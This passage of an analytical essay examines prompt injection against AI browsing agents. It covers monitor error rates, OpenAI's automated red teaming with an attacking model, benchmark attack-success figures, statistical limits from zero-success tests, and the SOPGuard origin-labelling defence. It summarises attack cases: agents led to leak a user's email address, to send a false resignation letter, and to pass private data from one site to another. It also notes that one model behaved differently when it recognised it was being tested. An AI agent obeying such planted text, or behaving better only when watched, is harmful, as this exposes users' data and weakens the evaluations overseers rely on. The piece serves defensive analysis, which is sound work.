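The monitor also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about 0.34%. Operator took a new screenshot after every action, so the chance of a false alarm grew with the length of the task. If screens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 50-screen task is 1 − (1 − 46/13,704)^50, or about 15%. Screens within a task often look alike, so the false alarms may have been concentrated in fewer tasks.

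The 90% precision also depended on the share of test screens that contained injections. If one screen in 10,000 on the real web carried an injection, then over a million screens the monitor would catch about 99 of the 100 injections but also stop the agent about 3,400 times for harmless text. Only about 3% of its alarms would be real. Users who had safely resumed thirty tasks after false alarms would have little reason to take the next warning seriously.

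After testers discovered new attacks in one session, OpenAI updated the monitor and raised its recall from 79% to 99% in a day. But 79% is probably the better estimate of its recall on attacks OpenAI hasn't yet seen. Rehberger was producing such attacks when he reworded his text between attempts.

OpenAI reported in May 2025 that the monitor had not changed when Operator moved to o3. A monitor that checks the current screen is particularly weak against data theft. In the Hacker News attack, neither the user's profile nor the text box was suspicious by itself, so the monitor's best chance was to recognise the innocent-looking GitHub issue as hostile.

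### Training a model to attack the agent

Companies look for such weaknesses through red teaming, which means attacking their own systems. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI automated this work for Operator's successors by using reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. The attacking model proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the browsing agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model then revises and retests the injection, several times if necessary, before submitting a final version.

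One attack that the attacking model found relies on a hostile e-mail in the user's inbox. When the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the e-mail and sends the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the reply. OpenAI says the attacking model also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in reports from outsiders. The company trained the agent against the new attacks and sent the improved version to all Atlas users.

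OpenAI found the attacks itself and could fix them, which is encouraging. But ten months after Rehberger published his demonstration, an automated search could still find a new class of attacks on OpenAI's current browsing agent. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that deterministic guarantees were difficult to give. The company had commercial reasons to say otherwise, so its admission is fairly strong evidence that no known method always works.

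### Much lower success rates in 2026

OpenAI has since trained a stronger attacking model, GPT-Red. OpenAI says its earlier models were highly vulnerable to GPT-Red's injections, and that training GPT-5.6 against them made that model much more robust. OpenAI continued the approach with GPT-6 Astra and reports that robustness to injections in third-party content rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in its internal tests.

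The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an eighteenfold improvement. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would need about 18 attempts for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once at the old rate, and about 330 at the new one. Real attempts aren't independent, so an attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer, and one who keeps repeating a bad idea may never succeed.

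The security company Gray Swan provides an outside test. It collects attacks through public competitions, and Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one of them. For Astra, Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, operate computers or call other software tools. The test estimates how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the harmful actions that attackers sought. The Decoder reports Gray Swan benchmark results for models from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

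| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

OpenAI and Anthropic published their figures separately and may have used different sets of attacks, so small differences between the companies mean little. The improvement within each company is clearer. However, Gray Swan collected the attacks for Astra's test in the first months of 2026, and Astra came out in September. A fixed set of older attacks is easier to resist than an attacker who studies the new model and adapts.

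Anthropic's results for browsing look even better. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. VentureBeat had reported that attackers hijacked the browser agent 31% of the time when it ran on Opus 4.8, before safeguards engaged. The two figures may come from different set-ups, since other safeguards can stop an attack that fools the model. VentureBeat also compared the safety documents of four AI developers and found that they differed on too many points to compare quickly.

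### What zero successes can show

OpenAI also found no successful attacks in two automated tests of dots. In the first, it ran the agent 100 times with 500 simulated e-mails each time, 166 of which GPT-Red had written as attacks. The resulting 16,600 attacks were meant to make the agent disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. In the second, GPT-Red repeatedly revised a single e-mail based on the agent's response to the previous version. It made 2,638 valid attempts across 100 such chains of revisions. GPT-Red also knew the agent's tools and its rules for asking permission, which a real attacker might not know.

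An attack that fails in every test could still succeed sometimes. If it works with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians use as an upper limit with 95% confidence. The limit is about 0.018%, or one in 5,500, for 16,600 attempts and about 0.11% for 2,638 attempts.

These limits are too low because the attempts weren't independent. The 166 hostile e-mails in a run all reached the same agent, which may have become more likely to reject later ones after seeing the first few. A real attacker might send one carefully written message to an otherwise harmless inbox. Counting each run as one trial gives 100 trials and an upper limit of about 3%. The 3% limit also applies to the chance that a chain of about 26 revised e-mails succeeds. By the same reasoning, Opus 5's record in 129 scenarios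 is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3% in scenarios of that kind.

Even the 3% limit applies only to attacks like those GPT-Red writes. OpenAI had trained Astra to resist GPT-Red, so the tests are little evidence of how it would handle other kinds of attack. OpenAI's human testers, who posed as colleagues and online services, found weaknesses in dots. Changes to the confirmation policy fixed some of these. OpenAI says the remaining attacks were often hard to reproduce and usually needed a lot of preparation, together with either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques across several apps. But people may well give permissive instructions to an agent meant to handle everything.

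Newer models won't necessarily be safer. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card for GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, reports that OpenAI had observed regressions in resistance to jailbreaks. Jailbreaks differ from prompt injections, but the finding is a reason not to assume that robustness only improves. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. A model that recognises a simulated inbox might be more careful there than in a real one.

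PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells AI security, so it benefits from finding weaknesses, while developers benefit from reporting few. But one successful attack is enough to show that a model is not immune, so even a long record of failed attacks can't prove immunity.

### Blocking data from moving between sites

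Another approach is to assume that hostile text will sometimes fool the model, and have ordinary software control where data can go. Browsers' same-origin policy does this for code but not for agents. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents moved private data between sites and built a version of the policy to stop them.

Wang and colleagues tested five browsing agents, including OpenAI's Atlas. In each trial, the user first had the agent do a task involving private information, such as details from a bank or airline account. The user then gave it a harmless task on a second site, where the attacker had planted a request for that information. The trials covered ten kinds of private page and five kinds of destination, including Reddit, GitHub and Google Forms. Nearly all the pages were synthetic, so no real data was at risk. They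 counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the information the attacker wanted.

All five agents leaked data often. Wang and colleagues ran Atlas by hand three times on each of the 50 combinations, and their results add up to 99 leaks in 150 runs. When the destination was a Google Form, Atlas leaked the data in 29 of 30 runs. With the open-source agents, they could also use a program that rewrote the planted text after each failure. For leaks from airline pages to Reddit, this raised one older agent's rate from 42% to 84%.

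These rates are far higher than those in the companies' own tests. Atlas ran on GPT-5.5, which is older than Astra, and the set-up also made the attack easier. The agent already had the private data in its history, and the user had just asked it to write something on the attacker's page, so the planted text only had to change what the agent wrote. A request for personal details also looks normal on a form.

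Wang and colleagues' defence, SOPGuard, labels everything the agent reads with the site it came from. When the agent uses labelled information to produce new text, the new text inherits the label. Before the agent writes anything into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's label with the page's origin. If they differ, it stops the agent and asks the user.

In the Hacker News attack, the e-mail address would have carried a Hacker News label, and the text box belonged to Rehberger's server. SOPGuard should therefore have stopped Operator before it typed the first letter. SOPGuard would not have needed to recognise the GitHub issue as an attack, and the missing "Submit" button would have made no difference.

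In the open-source browser BrowserOS, SOPGuard cut the rate of unauthorised transfers to zero. It made the browser 2.07% to 5.79% slower, and Wang and colleagues found no significant loss of usefulness on four sets of tasks. It would be more of a hindrance to someone whose errands often cross sites, because the agent would have to ask before, for example, copying a flight time from an e-mail into a calendar on another site. Separating sites by origin is also strict, since even "example.com" and "www.example.com" count as different origins.

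SOPGuard's labels at least let it prompt the user with a useful question, but the user still makes the final decision and may approve a request they should reject. The zero means that no data moved without approval, but data the user approved could still reach an attacker.

The rule also doesn't prevent harm within one site. If a hostile e-mail gets an agent to forward the user's tax documents, the agent reads and sends them on the same webmail site, so the origins match and SOPGuard allows it. For the same reason, it would allow the false resignation letter and the copying of private code into a public GitHub comment. Stopping these actions requires rules about who may receive the information as well as which site it is on.

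### OpenAI's answer to the argument

In March 2026 OpenAI compared an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to or threaten the worker, and some will succeed. The employer still allows refunds, but uses software to cap the amount and flag suspicious messages, which limits the damage one fooled worker can do. OpenAI wants to protect agents the same way and gives Safe Url as an example.

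OpenAI thus largely accepts that a persistent attacker will sometimes fool the agent. It even doubts filters that try to separate malicious text from ordinary text, because a well-made attack can be as hard to recognise as a lie. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 was disguised as a routine e-mail about a company restructuring. It worked in half of the tests in which the user asked for research on the day's e-mails. OpenAI would limit what a fooled agent can do, whereas Willison would avoid giving the agent the dangerous combination at all.

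The comparison works better for money than for secrets. A company can cap refunds at $50 and absorb the loss, but leaking even one medical record can do harm. Workers also differ, so a lie that fools one may not fool the next, whereas millions of copies of an agent share the same model. An attacker who finds text that works can post it where many of them will read it. At a success rate of 0.21%, an attack on a page read by a million agents would succeed about 2,100 times.

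Whether to give an agent access to an account depends on how much harm a leak would do and how much the agent needs the account. The possibility of an attack isn't by itself a reason to withhold every account, since people give human assistants access to their calendars and e-mail even though assistants fall for scams too. A leaked address from a Hacker News profile is a nuisance, but access to a main e-mail account can let an attacker reset the passwords to many other accounts.

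For many errands the user can avoid the choice by giving the agent a separate e-mail account for bookings and deliveries, or by starting a fresh session, as Willison advised when Operator launched. OpenAI similarly advises Atlas users to stay logged out unless the task needs an account, and then to sign in only to the sites required. It also recommends giving narrow instructions rather than asking the agent to review all e-mails and do whatever is needed. Neither a separate account nor a fresh session helps someone who wants an agent to answer their real e-mail, because the agent must be able to read private messages and send replies.
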